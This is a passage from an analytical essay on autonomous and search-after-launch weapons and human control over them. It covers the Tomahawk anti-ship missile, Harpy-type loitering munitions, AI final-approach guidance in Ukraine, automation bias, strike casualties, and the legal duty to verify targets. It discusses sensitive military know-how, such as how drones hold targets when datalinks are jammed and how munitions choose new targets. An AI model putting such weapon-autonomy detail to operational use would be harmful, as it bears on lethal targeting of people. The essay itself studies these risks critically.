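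The other weapon, CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was a deep-water mine that released a homing torpedo. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives its published range as 8,000 yards, enough to cover a circle of nearly 170 square kilometres. Work considers the risk of an unintended attack extremely low because the mine listened only for submarines, friendly crews knew where the minefields were, and there were no civilian objects at that depth. The last claim is slightly too strong, since civilian research submersibles exist, but deep water contains far fewer lookalikes than a road network. The two decisions were more than a decade apart, so other things may also have changed, including how much risk the Pentagon would accept.

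### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The US Navy fielded one missile that could search a wide area of sea for ships. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile entered service in 1982 and could fly several hundred miles. This was much farther than the launching ship's sensors could detect a target, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the enemy ship first. The crew then fired the missile towards the target's estimated position. If the missile found nothing there, it flew a search pattern over the waters the target could have reached since launch.

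The crew normally had a particular ship in mind, so the attack began as a lock-on after launch. But according to *Army of None*, the missile could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant ship, and the wider it searched, the more likely it was to find a merchant ship first. Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The risk might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but a crew was unlikely to get permission to fire in a lesser conflict. McGrath also worried about wasting a costly missile on an area with no valid target.

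The Navy had evidence for such doubts from exercises in the 1970s and early 1980s, which tested whether satellites and other distant sensors could guide attacks on ships beyond the horizon. According to Hess and Holland's *Before and After Outlaw Shark*, the sensors did not report some vessels near the target, including some that might have drawn the missile away. Crews therefore did not know how many lookalikes were present, and could not calculate m for a particular launch.

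No one ever fired the missile in combat, so there is no record of how often it would have hit the wrong ship. Doubt about its targets may not have been the only reason the Navy withdrew it in the early 1990s. A 2016 U.S. Naval Institute history attributes its short career to the difficulty of identifying ships hundreds of miles away and to how far a fast ship could move during the missile's flight. But according to Hess and Holland, by the time of the withdrawal an improved satellite system was reporting friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown ships to the fleet within seconds. When the Navy finished installing the receivers, Soviet warships were going to sea much less often and most of the missiles had been converted to attack targets on land.

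A later American weapon, the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, still has to search for a ship that has moved since launch. *Army of None* describes a simulation video from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in which the missile detects five objects, narrows them to three and identifies one as the cruiser a sailor chose before firing. The video is advertising and gives no error rate, but it shows how choosing a particular ship can reduce the risk of a wrong strike. The missile can reject other enemy warships as well as merchant ships, provided its sensors can tell them apart.

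## How flight time makes earlier information less reliable

One probable reason for the Tomahawk anti-ship missile's short service life was that the enemy ship kept moving while the missile flew. Every strike relies on information gathered earlier, and some of it may stop being true before the weapon hits. The delay between gathering the information and the strike is often called "flight time", but it can have three parts. The wait before launch is the time between a person's last look at the target or search area and the launch. Transit is the flight to the target or the edge of the search area. Loiter is the time between arrival and the strike. A bomb aimed at fixed coordinates has no loiter, while a Harpy may spend most of its flight loitering.

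A weapon's specifications cover only transit and loiter, although the wait before launch can be the longest of the three.

### A school with an old label

On 28 February 2026 a strike on the Iranian town of Minab hit a primary school and killed many children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. According to Just Security, an American law and policy site, the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. In March The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary American findings that the strike, which the US military had carried out with a Tomahawk cruise missile, resulted from outdated target data. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

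A Tomahawk flies for a few hours at most, so nearly all the delay came before launch. Officers at US Central Command reportedly took the coordinates from intelligence data that still labelled the building as part of the base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats press reports that the imagery was seven years old and that an analyst had noted the changes in 2019 in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database.

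The age of the imagery can't be the whole explanation. According to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's summary of American reports, commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. A photograph from 2019 should therefore have been recent enough to show a school, but nobody used it to correct the older label. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven, the American targeting system, to flag outdated entries. Its maker, Palantir, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

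The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's December 2015 instruction, *Damage Estimate Methodology*, sets a much stricter standard for the age of imagery. An analyst who cannot use images less than 90 days old to estimate civilian harm must tell the commander about the added risk. The instruction also describes the estimates as "perishable".

### A train, a ceasefire and a surrender

Traffic can change within seconds, whereas a building's use seldom changes during a short flight. On 12 April 1999 an American aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, which NATO considered part of a supply route to Kosovo. A passenger train reached the bridge while the bomb was in the air, and the strike killed at least ten people.

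General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, said the pilot had been watching the aim point on a five-inch screen and saw movement less than a second before impact. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who studied the cockpit video, argued that the crew had much longer. A committee at the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed the case and concluded that even on Wenz's figures the crew probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds to react.

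The crew then circled back and aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge. The train had slid forward, smoke and cloud hid the view, and this bomb hit the train too. The committee disagreed about whether the second launch was reckless, though it recommended against investigating either launch. The disagreement is understandable, because the crew did not know about the train before the first launch but knew before the second that they had just hit one.

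A weapon that loiters leaves more time for such changes. Suppose a ceasefire begins at midnight. A missile with a four-minute flight will strike after midnight only if launched after 23:56, but a munition that can fly for nine hours might do so if launched any time after 15:00. A commander who knows about the ceasefire in advance can set the search to end earlier, but that doesn't help if the two governments agree at 22:00 to stop immediately. Soldiers who surrender give no advance notice. If a radar crew surrendered but left the radar transmitting, a Harpy would still dive on it.

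### How quickly a last look loses its value

Two invented examples give an idea of the speed. In one, a drone crew sees a missile launcher on a lorry that can drive at 40 km/h, then loses sight of it. If the lorry can go in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle:

area = π × (speed × time)²

In the other, someone checks a site and finds no civilians there. Civilian vehicles arrive every 30 minutes on average, independently of one another and at the same rate all day. The chance that none has come after t minutes is:

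e^(−t/30)

| Time since the last look | Area the lorry could have reached | Chance that no civilian vehicle has come |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 5.6 km² | 94% |
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 72% |
| 1 hour | 5,000 km² | 14% |
| 2.5 hours | 31,000 km² | Under 1% |

The circle is an upper limit if 40 km/h is the lorry's top speed. Rivers, woods and gaps between roads rule out much of it. On a single straight road, the lorry would be somewhere along a 13 km stretch after 10 minutes, and it may not have moved at all. But a planner who does not know which way it went may send a weapon to search the whole circle. With the false-match rate and traffic from the earlier launcher example, searching the area the lorry could reach in one minute carries a 1.5% risk of hitting a civilian vehicle. After 10 minutes, the risk is about 69%.

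The calculation for the site fails when traffic is uneven. An average of one vehicle every 30 minutes is 48 a day, but 40 of them might come during a two-hour rush. The chance that none arrives within 10 minutes is then about 4% during the rush and 94% for the rest of the day. Arrivals may not be independent either, since trains follow timetables and people may run towards an explosion to help.

The formula also counts vehicles that have arrived and left again. If vehicles stay for 10 minutes on average, the chance that at least one is present levels off at about 28%. By the end of the first hour, the risk is the same as if nobody had checked.

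American damage estimates mostly leave this risk out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude passing cars, people walking down the street and other civilians whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, so civilians may still be present when an estimate predicts no civilian casualties. The Joint Chiefs advise analysts to study the "pattern of life" (who usually comes and goes, and when) and to time attacks to avoid gatherings where possible.

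### Fixed, moving and emitting targets

A bridge does not move, so accurate coordinates for it are as good after three hours as after three minutes. Information about the traffic on it goes out of date much faster, as it did at Grdelica. For a tank crossing an empty desert, the position goes out of date first. After an hour, its identification as a tank will still be valid and it will probably still be far from any civilians, but it may be 40 km away.

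A weapon whose sensor follows a moving tank can correct for the tank's movement, but the tank may lead it towards people. The Joint Chiefs list the weapon's flight time, the delay between clearance and launch, and the target's speed and manoeuvres as separate sources of uncertainty. Under a method they allow, an analyst draws a danger zone around each civilian building near the target's likely route, and rates the risk as low only if reasonably confident that the target will be outside every zone when the weapon explodes.

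A radar's signal reveals its position only while it transmits. During the four and a half minutes of a HARM's flight, a mobile radar that switched off and left immediately at 40 km/h could travel 3 km, though its crew would probably need some of that time to pack up. If the radar transmits again, a munition loitering nearby can detect the new signal, but the launching crew's information about the street around the radar dates from launch or earlier.

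### When a longer flight helps

More time in the air can make a strike safer if someone is watching. Gettinger and Holland Michel point out in *Loitering Munitions* (2017) that users can follow a possible target for a long time before they strike, and that some models let them call off an attack in mid-flight. A mortar crew can do neither once it has fired. The operator of a munition with a camera can look again from another side, or wait for a bus to drive away.

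In the site example, the chance that a vehicle has arrived unseen depends on the time since the last careful look. If an operator looks 20 seconds before impact and sees that the site is empty, the chance that no vehicle arrives in those 20 seconds is about 99%, whether the munition has been flying for 10 minutes or for two and a half hours. Without an observer, the last look was at launch or earlier, so a vehicle could have arrived at any time during the flight.

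This assumes that the observer notices and understands what is there. On 29 August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing it was part of a planned attack on the airport. According to a briefing by General Kenneth McKenzie (U.S. Central Command, 2021), the car backed into a compound at 4:51 p.m. and a missile hit it at 4:53. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the car had posed no threat.

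Video from two minutes before launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. The CIA then warned that civilians were probably in the area, according to Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand's *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, but the missile was already in the air, seconds from the car.

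McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, but also that his forces had lacked the time to establish a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because the observers had followed the car all day but it had been in that compound for only two minutes. They probably knew far more about its journey than about who lived there. They also thought waiting was dangerous, because the airport was only about three kilometres away.

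Over the eight hours they grew more confident in a mistaken belief. For example, they took the items that several men loaded into the boot for explosives. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributed the mistake to execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. A person who has already decided what a car is for may fit each new observation to that belief, so extra observations add much less evidence than their number suggests. The Joint Chiefs' instruction attributes most incidents of collateral damage to misidentified targets, and a shorter flight would not prevent those incidents.

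A munition that flies for hours without an observer loses even the imperfect chances an observer has to notice changes near the target. It takes many sensor readings but uses them only to search for a match, so no one learns from them when the school day ends or whether a family has moved in next door. It will wait for a bus to leave only if someone has programmed it to recognize buses and wait. No one can call it off without a datalink, and each additional hour of flight may bring a false match. According to Brookings, few other weapons both rely so heavily on sensor data and have so long to find a target.

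### Delay and control over a projectile

Devitt, a philosopher, argues that control over a projectile depends on how long a human decision takes to have its effect, and on what might interfere in the meantime. In her example, an expert archer senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull, while a novice, who may want to hit the bullseye just as much, shoots rashly and so has less control. Neither can do anything once the arrow has gone, so the expert's advantage lies in skill and in judging the conditions beforehand.

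Devitt then imagines an arrow with stabilizers that return it to its programmed path. No human controls this arrow in flight, but it still carries out human intent. She compares it to Tomahawks and to loitering munitions that keep going towards a target a person has selected. The stabilizers can correct for wind, but they can't redirect the arrow if a child walks into the targeted building. Devitt writes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people have accepted such a death as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired did their best with what they knew and were unlucky.

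That defence is weaker when the delay is long and the user could have foreseen the change. At the invented site, the chance that a civilian vehicle is present two minutes after a clear look is about 6%, and a planner might fairly call that bad luck. After two and a half hours it is about 28%, and anyone who knows the traffic and launches anyway has accepted that risk. But the length of the delay isn't enough to judge by, because an hour's flight to a warship alone in mid-ocean may involve less uncertainty than a minute's flight to a market.

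Devitt thinks it would be just for a projectile to abort by itself if a child walks into the target area. She finds it harder to judge a weapon that reduces harm by choosing which corner of a building to hit, faster than any person could. The result might be justified if the weapon's reasoning is sound, but she leaves open whether a human would still be in meaningful control. Such a weapon would act on newer information than its operator had, but it would also make the final judgement itself.

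## What a human can still do after launch

After launch, people can change what a weapon hits only through a datalink, the radio or other connection that lets an operator view the weapon's sensor feed and send it commands. Even with a perfect link, the operator's control depends on their role. Some operators pick the target themselves, some approve or reject what software proposes, and some watch an attack that will go ahead unless they stop it.

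| Role | What the person sees | Time to act | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target from live video | The camera picture | Until the fuel or battery runs low or the target leaves | No strike |
| Approving the weapon's proposal | The picture, with an object that software has marked | As long as the weapon can wait and the object stays in view | No strike |
| Watching with power to abort | The picture or a status display | Until the weapon can no longer turn away, often seconds | Strike |
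| No contact | Nothing | None | Strike, unless the weapon finds no match or breaks off by itself |

An operator who is distracted, overworked or unsure will often do nothing. This prevents the strike if the operator has to choose or approve the target, but lets it go ahead if the operator is monitoring it with the power to abort.

An operator who chooses a target from live video can correct most mistakes that a camera can reveal. If the supposed army lorry turns out to be a school bus, the operator can look for another target. If people are standing beside a real army lorry, the operator can wait.

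A person who approves proposals can reject a false match but cannot correct a miss, because the software does not mark the objects it overlooks. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that one of the ministry's recognition systems finds 70% of the enemy equipment visible in video from the front. An operator who looked only at the system's proposals would never consider the other 30%. *Smart weapons* does not report how often the system marks something harmless, the error that approval is supposed to catch.

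An operator who supervises a munition after launch can abort the attack only by acting quickly. A munition that dives from 500 metres at 200 km/h hits the ground in nine seconds. The operator has to notice a problem, decide and send the command in less time than that, because the munition also needs room to turn.

If operators have no contact with a munition after launch, they can use what they learn from its strike only for the next launch. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, after the reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, in which quadcopters attacked whatever they found, operators had to fly other drones into the area to see what the quadcopters had hit.

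### Holding a target when the link fails

The human's role can change several times during a single flight, and in Ukraine jamming often forces the change. Pilots steer most small attack drones there by watching video from the drone's camera. If jamming cuts the radio link shortly before impact, an ordinary drone usually misses. Final-approach guidance solves this by letting software fly the last stretch.

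NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew it towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car on his monitor, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone then followed the moving car by itself. Its software can control the flight for up to the last 500 metres, which would take 18 seconds at 100 km/h. In an interview with Breaking Defense (2025), Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher, gave a range of 100 to 1,000 metres for Ukrainian systems, which would take about 4 to 36 seconds at the same speed.

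The pilot chooses the car before the software takes over, so losing the link afterwards doesn't change who picked the target. This is similar to lock-on before launch, except that the lock comes mid-flight, when the pilot has a closer and more recent view. *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn) likewise describes the TFL-1 as able to continue without a datalink after a human has chosen the target.

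Once the link fails, the pilot can no longer abort the strike. If the car stops to pick up a child, the pilot will not see it. The pilot also cannot tell whether the software has started tracking another vehicle instead of the car. At the invented site from the discussion of flight time, a civilian vehicle arrives every 30 minutes on average, so the chance that one arrives during 18 seconds without contact is about 1%. On a street where one arrives every 30 seconds on average, the chance is about 45%.

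When the link is poor, an operator may be able to see that something is wrong without knowing whether an abort command will get through. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes a strike on a Russian vehicle in which the link was patchy but the lock on the target held. The operator saw a red marker bouncing on the screen as the drone closed in, and the unit used further drones to confirm the hit.

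Armed forces accept this loss because the guidance works. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures measure whether drones reached their targets, not whether the pilots had identified those targets correctly.

### Software that may choose again

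The link can also fail before the pilot has locked on to anything, or the software can lose the chosen vehicle behind a house. Designers have to decide what the drone does in these cases. It might crash in an empty field, continue to the last known position or look for another target. If the software is allowed to choose another vehicle, the drone becomes a search-after-launch weapon when the link fails, even though the pilot launched it with a particular vehicle in mind.

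Wood and colleagues distinguish two uses of such "last mile" autonomy. Some weapons always make the final selection themselves, within limits people have set. Others become autonomous only when communication fails. This fallback group, however, includes both drones that keep the pilot's target and drones that may pick a new one. Wood and colleagues mention the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software can reportedly "capture fixed targets" in an emergency without an operator. That description doesn't make clear whether the missile recovers a target the operator had chosen or finds a different one.

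Wood and colleagues also question the missile's training. Its software learned from more than 800,000 images, which they point out would make less than ten hours of film. The comparison is a little unfair, since 800,000 varied photographs would contain far more information than a film in which each frame nearly repeats the last. But their worry is reasonable, because the number of images does not show how often the missile would mistake a civilian lorry for a tank.

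Russia's V2U drone may have no link to an operator at all. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian specialists who examined V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognize objects but no parts for communicating with an operator. From this evidence and the drone's behaviour in combat, she concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. If she is right, people can influence a V2U's strike only through what they decide before launch, as with the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

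### How widely each arrangement is used

Final-approach guidance is now common in Ukraine. NPR reported in October 2026 that dozens of units use The Fourth Law's drone, and the defence ministry counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use for strikes. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 in short-range drones and to 2026 in drones that attack supply routes further back. Price helps explain the spread, as the cheapest version of the TFL-1 guidance unit costs $150, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026).

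The ministry insists that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and attacking a target. *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), by the Kyiv research centre KSE Institute, describes military AI in Ukraine as "still mainly human-in-the-loop". UNITED24 Media reports that ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation. But Fedorov's account of strikes in Crimea suggests that Ukraine has made at least some exceptions for tests.

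Russia uses a similar mixture. The Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, cited in *The Strategist*, says that Russian forces already make extensive use of drones with onboard target recognition and final-approach guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026. She adds that some Russian designs can find and select targets without an operator, but this doesn't establish that the drones over Kyiv did so.

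None of these sources gives the share of strikes in which humans played each role. Counts of companies, systems and units show that final-approach guidance is widespread, but the evidence for drones that choose targets without contact with an operator comes mostly from wreckage and a few accounts of tests. Strikes that a supervising operator could have aborted are especially hard to count, because to an outside observer they look the same as strikes that nobody could have stopped.

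### What manufacturers say about human approval

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts tried to establish how much control operators have over these weapons. They compiled public information on 24 models from ten states, using manufacturers' brochures, government statements, the specialist press, earlier catalogues and social media. Where possible, they started with material from manufacturers and defence ministries. Native speakers helped with the Chinese and Russian sources.

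Manufacturers advertised most of the 24 munitions as needing a person to designate or confirm a target before a strike. According to the makers or other sources, a majority also had an abort function, which would let an operator call off the attack if, for example, a civilian walked into view. But at least eight models appeared to have software for recognizing targets or other objects, and Bode and Watts conclude that the munitions seem to have a "latent" ability to attack without further human input. For some models, then, the requirement for approval may depend on a setting or rule that an armed force could change.

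They also argue that automation has already weakened operators' ability to judge a particular target, so human control may be "more nominal than meaningful". One reason is workload. The Polish manufacturer WB Group has claimed that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. If all ten needed a decision within the same minute, the operator would have an average of six seconds for each.

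This part of the argument is plausible but less well supported than the catalogue. Bode and Watts did not observe operators or measure how often they caught mistakes. They acknowledge gaps in their evidence, such as the scarcity of information on Taiwanese models, and say they cannot tell whether armed forces use the functions that manufacturers advertise.

They also warn that companies may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to buyers and play it down to critics. For example, before the UN report on Libya, STM advertised its Kargu-2 drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes". Afterwards, the company said the operator had performed the strike entirely. It is hard to know whether the drone itself had changed.

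### When approval adds little

An operator's approval is useful evidence only if the operator might have said no. Psychologists have studied how readily people defer to machines, though mostly with volunteers rather than soldiers.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students watched gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer that alerted them to most problems. These students noticed 59% of the problems the computer missed, while students without a computer noticed 97%. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time. The likely mistake for someone supervising an attack is missing an unannounced problem, while for someone approving a proposal it is following bad advice.

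In a more recent experiment that came closer to targeting, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed volunteers pictures labelled as enemies or civilians, then showed one again without its label. The volunteers said whether it showed an enemy or civilians, heard a robot's opinion and chose whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot's opinions were random. When the robot disagreed, the volunteers changed their minds in about 58% of cases in one study and 67% in another, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 50%.

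The pictures were deliberately hard to remember, so the volunteers had reason to doubt themselves. Experience with AI may also matter. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more.

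An invented example shows how much an operator's deference to the weapon can reduce the share of approved strikes that are correct. The weapon from the discussion of base rates made 90 correct matches and 99 false ones, so 47.6% of its matches were right. Suppose an operator who judged independently would approve 95% of the correct matches and reject 80% of the false ones. About 81% of the approved strikes would then be right. If the same operator deferred to the weapon in two-thirds of their disagreements, only about 55% would be right. In both cases, a log would record a human approval for every strike.

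Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that having a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the AI. He adds that a pilot who disagrees with it and turns out to be right changes nothing, which is an overstatement because a correct refusal can save a life. But there is no wreckage to show that the pilot was right, while a mistaken refusal may be obvious the same day if a real target escapes.

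### The Tornado and the minute before firing

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the operators accepted the classification and fired.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the operators had about a minute to decide. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications to get a wider picture of the air traffic. The operators had also learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. Human approval added little because nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the computer they were supposed to check.

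*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives a much shorter time, less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The inquiry's figure is more reliable because its investigators reconstructed the engagement. ARI uses the case to support a new rule requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack.

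Its analyst Jacqueline Viteznik bases the figure mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a basic picture of the situation, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. She also cites research showing that position reports arriving ten seconds late made it harder to tell friend from foe. The rule would exempt defences against incoming rockets and missiles, and commanders could waive it if they had an operational need.

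The driving studies are good evidence that an instant click cannot be a considered decision. They are weaker evidence that five seconds is enough, because a driver looks up at a familiar road, while an operator may have to identify an unfamiliar vehicle on a small screen. The research on late position reports is about out-of-date data and does not establish how long a person should think.

If the inquiry is right that the Patriot operators had about a minute, ARI's five-second rule would not have stopped them from firing when they did. The inquiry found that a longer delay probably would have helped, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The operators needed new information, and a pause is most valuable when some is likely to arrive. ARI accepts that its rule would not have solved the problem by itself and describes five seconds as a minimum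 that commanders could extend.

The rule would also not cover some of the weapons discussed here. With final-approach guidance, the pilot usually chooses the target, so there may be no machine recommendation to review. If a Harpy is out of contact, no operator could use a five-second pause. Still, the rule seems a sensible minimum for operators who approve proposals, and the delay seems small, since a lorry at 40 km/h travels only 56 metres in five seconds.

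### Human error as the baseline

People also misidentify targets when no machine advises them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made while leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. His men had been fighting in the mountains for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, but they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

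Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have prevented this. He still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, because a person can interpret behaviour and context. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and he argues that software can only compare pixels with patterns it has learned. He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less for them to misidentify.

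His own case counts against the argument, since he had the experience and context he values and still got it wrong. It does support his proposal that software should inform the decision, but the software could also have added a fourth mistaken assessment to the three that already agreed.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, makes a much stronger argument about human error in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls fear and anger. Decades of psychological research, he writes, show that no such person exists, least of all in combat, where soldiers, unlike machines, can panic or seek revenge.

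Heller is right that the comparison should use real soldiers, but it should also use real machines. The tests of recognition software found that it fails under camouflage and in unfamiliar places. A fault in shared software can also recur in every weapon that carries it, while a tired soldier's mistake may affect only one firefight. We cannot tell from Ramos's single case or from general research on human bias whether soldiers or machines make more mistakes in a particular task.

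A fair trial would give people and machines the same scenes, with a realistic mix of targets, civilians and decoys. The people would be trained operators, as tired and hurried as they are in war, using the screens and links they have in the field. Researchers would count wrong strikes, missed targets and attacks rightly called off. They would also record who was harmed, since hitting a full bus is worse than hitting an empty lorry.

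The trial would need to test a person alone, a weapon alone and the two together. Holbrook's volunteers did worse with a robot adviser than without one, so a team's performance cannot be worked out from that of its members. The trial would also need to include the choice of target and search area before launch. A careful commander who sends a mediocre weapon to an empty stretch of sea may cause less harm than an excellent operator who has three seconds to look at a crowded street.

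## What the law requires before a strike

The main legal text on checking a target before an attack is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are attacking a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but Sari notes that the rule is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

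Planners can check a designated target, but a crew that launches a Harpy has no particular target to check. Lawyers disagree about what the crew must do instead.

### Everything feasible

Under one of the ICRC's first drafts of the protocol, planners "shall ensure" that their targets are military objectives. Britain objected at the treaty conference that this duty was absolute and unrealistic, and states agreed instead to require planners to do everything feasible to verify their targets. A commander who makes every practicable check therefore hasn't broken this rule if the strike still hits the wrong building, but skipping an easy check breaks it even if the building turns out to be full of ammunition.

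What is feasible depends on the circumstances. New Zealand's military manual tells commanders to consider what reconnaissance they have, how complete and reliable their information is, and how much danger their forces would face in gathering more. An aircrew sent to look for a hidden radar might learn more than a Harpy can, but enemy missiles might shoot down their aircraft.

At the conference, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could carry out such a duty. The British manual now applies it to anyone with some discretion over the attack, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. That seems to include an operator who can approve or reject a munition's proposal.

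The duty also lasts until the attack begins. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require staff to keep reassessing an object after it is placed on an approved target list. At Minab, an analyst's note about the school was reportedly stored outside the target database, but poor record-keeping would not be a good excuse. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and tell forces to use the technical means they have.

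Sari divides the duty into four parts. Someone has to gather information about the object, judge how reliable that information is, classify the object under the law, and confirm that the object about to be struck is the one they classified. For the suspected ammunition warehouse in NATO's targeting cycle, analysts gather the information, reviewers judge it, a board classifies the building, and the crew confirms just before the strike that it is the same building.

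### How sure is sure enough

The protocol does not set a level of certainty. Sari collects the standards that states, courts and commentators have used.

| Source | When an attack may go ahead |
|---|---|
| ICRC's 1987 commentary | Even slight doubt means the attacker must first seek more information |
| France and Spain | With "reasonable certainty" that the target is a military objective |
| Norway | If the target is more likely than not to be lawful |
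| Britain | Unless "substantial doubt" remains |
| United States | With an honest belief held in good faith, not "mere speculation" |
| Israel's Supreme Court | With thoroughly verified information, when the target is a civilian said to be taking part in the fighting |

Many lawyers reject the ICRC commentary's standard as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Norway and France may also differ less than they appear to. The French manual's wording closely follows NATO's definition of positive identification, and Sari regards such operational standards as policy for applying the law, not as evidence of what the law requires.

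Only Norway's standard translates readily into a number, which is anything above 50%. Alone, it would allow nearly as many wrong strikes as right ones. But commanders must also do everything feasible to verify the target. A commander who is 60% sure, and could be 95% sure after waiting ten minutes for a drone to look, must wait unless there is a good military reason not to.

A commander using a search-after-launch weapon has to be sure enough about whatever the weapon will find. In the hypothetical search for one missile launcher among civilian vehicles, about 99% of strikes hit the launcher if the search area is 1 square kilometre, 75% if it is 25 and 39% if it is 100. A commander who applied Norway's standard to those figures could accept a search area of 25 square kilometres but not 100. No manual settles whether 75% amounts to "reasonable certainty", though few planners would consider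 it enough for a building they had chosen themselves.

Sari thinks the certainty required depends on the military advantage of the strike and on how much harm a misidentification would do, so the search for a fixed threshold is a mistake. This is sensible for a human commander, who can demand more evidence about a vehicle in a market than about one alone in a desert. It is harder to build into a munition like the Harpy, because someone sets its match threshold before launch and the same threshold applies in both places.

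### When the check has to be finished

The ICRC argues that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, and that they must do so when they activate the weapon because nobody intervenes between activation and the strike. In its view, they must consider every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its search area and at any time while it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. It compares this with the treaty rules on landmines, several of which apply when someone lays the mine, not when a victim sets it off.

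A Harpy planner would therefore have to judge whether a strike would be lawful at every place where a listed radar might switch on, at any time until the fuel runs out. This might take minutes for open sea but be impossible for a town. The ICRC says such an assessment is possible only under strict limits. It considers an attack on troop carriers indiscriminate, and so unlawful, if civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected" to trigger a strike. It doesn't say how probable such a strike must be to count as reasonably expected. The invented weapon hits a civilian vehicle in 23% of launches over 25 square kilometres, which seems well above any defensible threshold.

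Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual object to be attacked, and a search weapon has no such object at activation. He cites the rule's wording, "the objectives to be attacked", and court decisions. When the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it did not accept an unsupported claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. It looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In a later case, it refused to judge attacks by the general character of the zones they hit. On this reading, the crew of a search weapon cannot finish the check before launch, and the duty continues until something confirms that the individual object is a lawful target.

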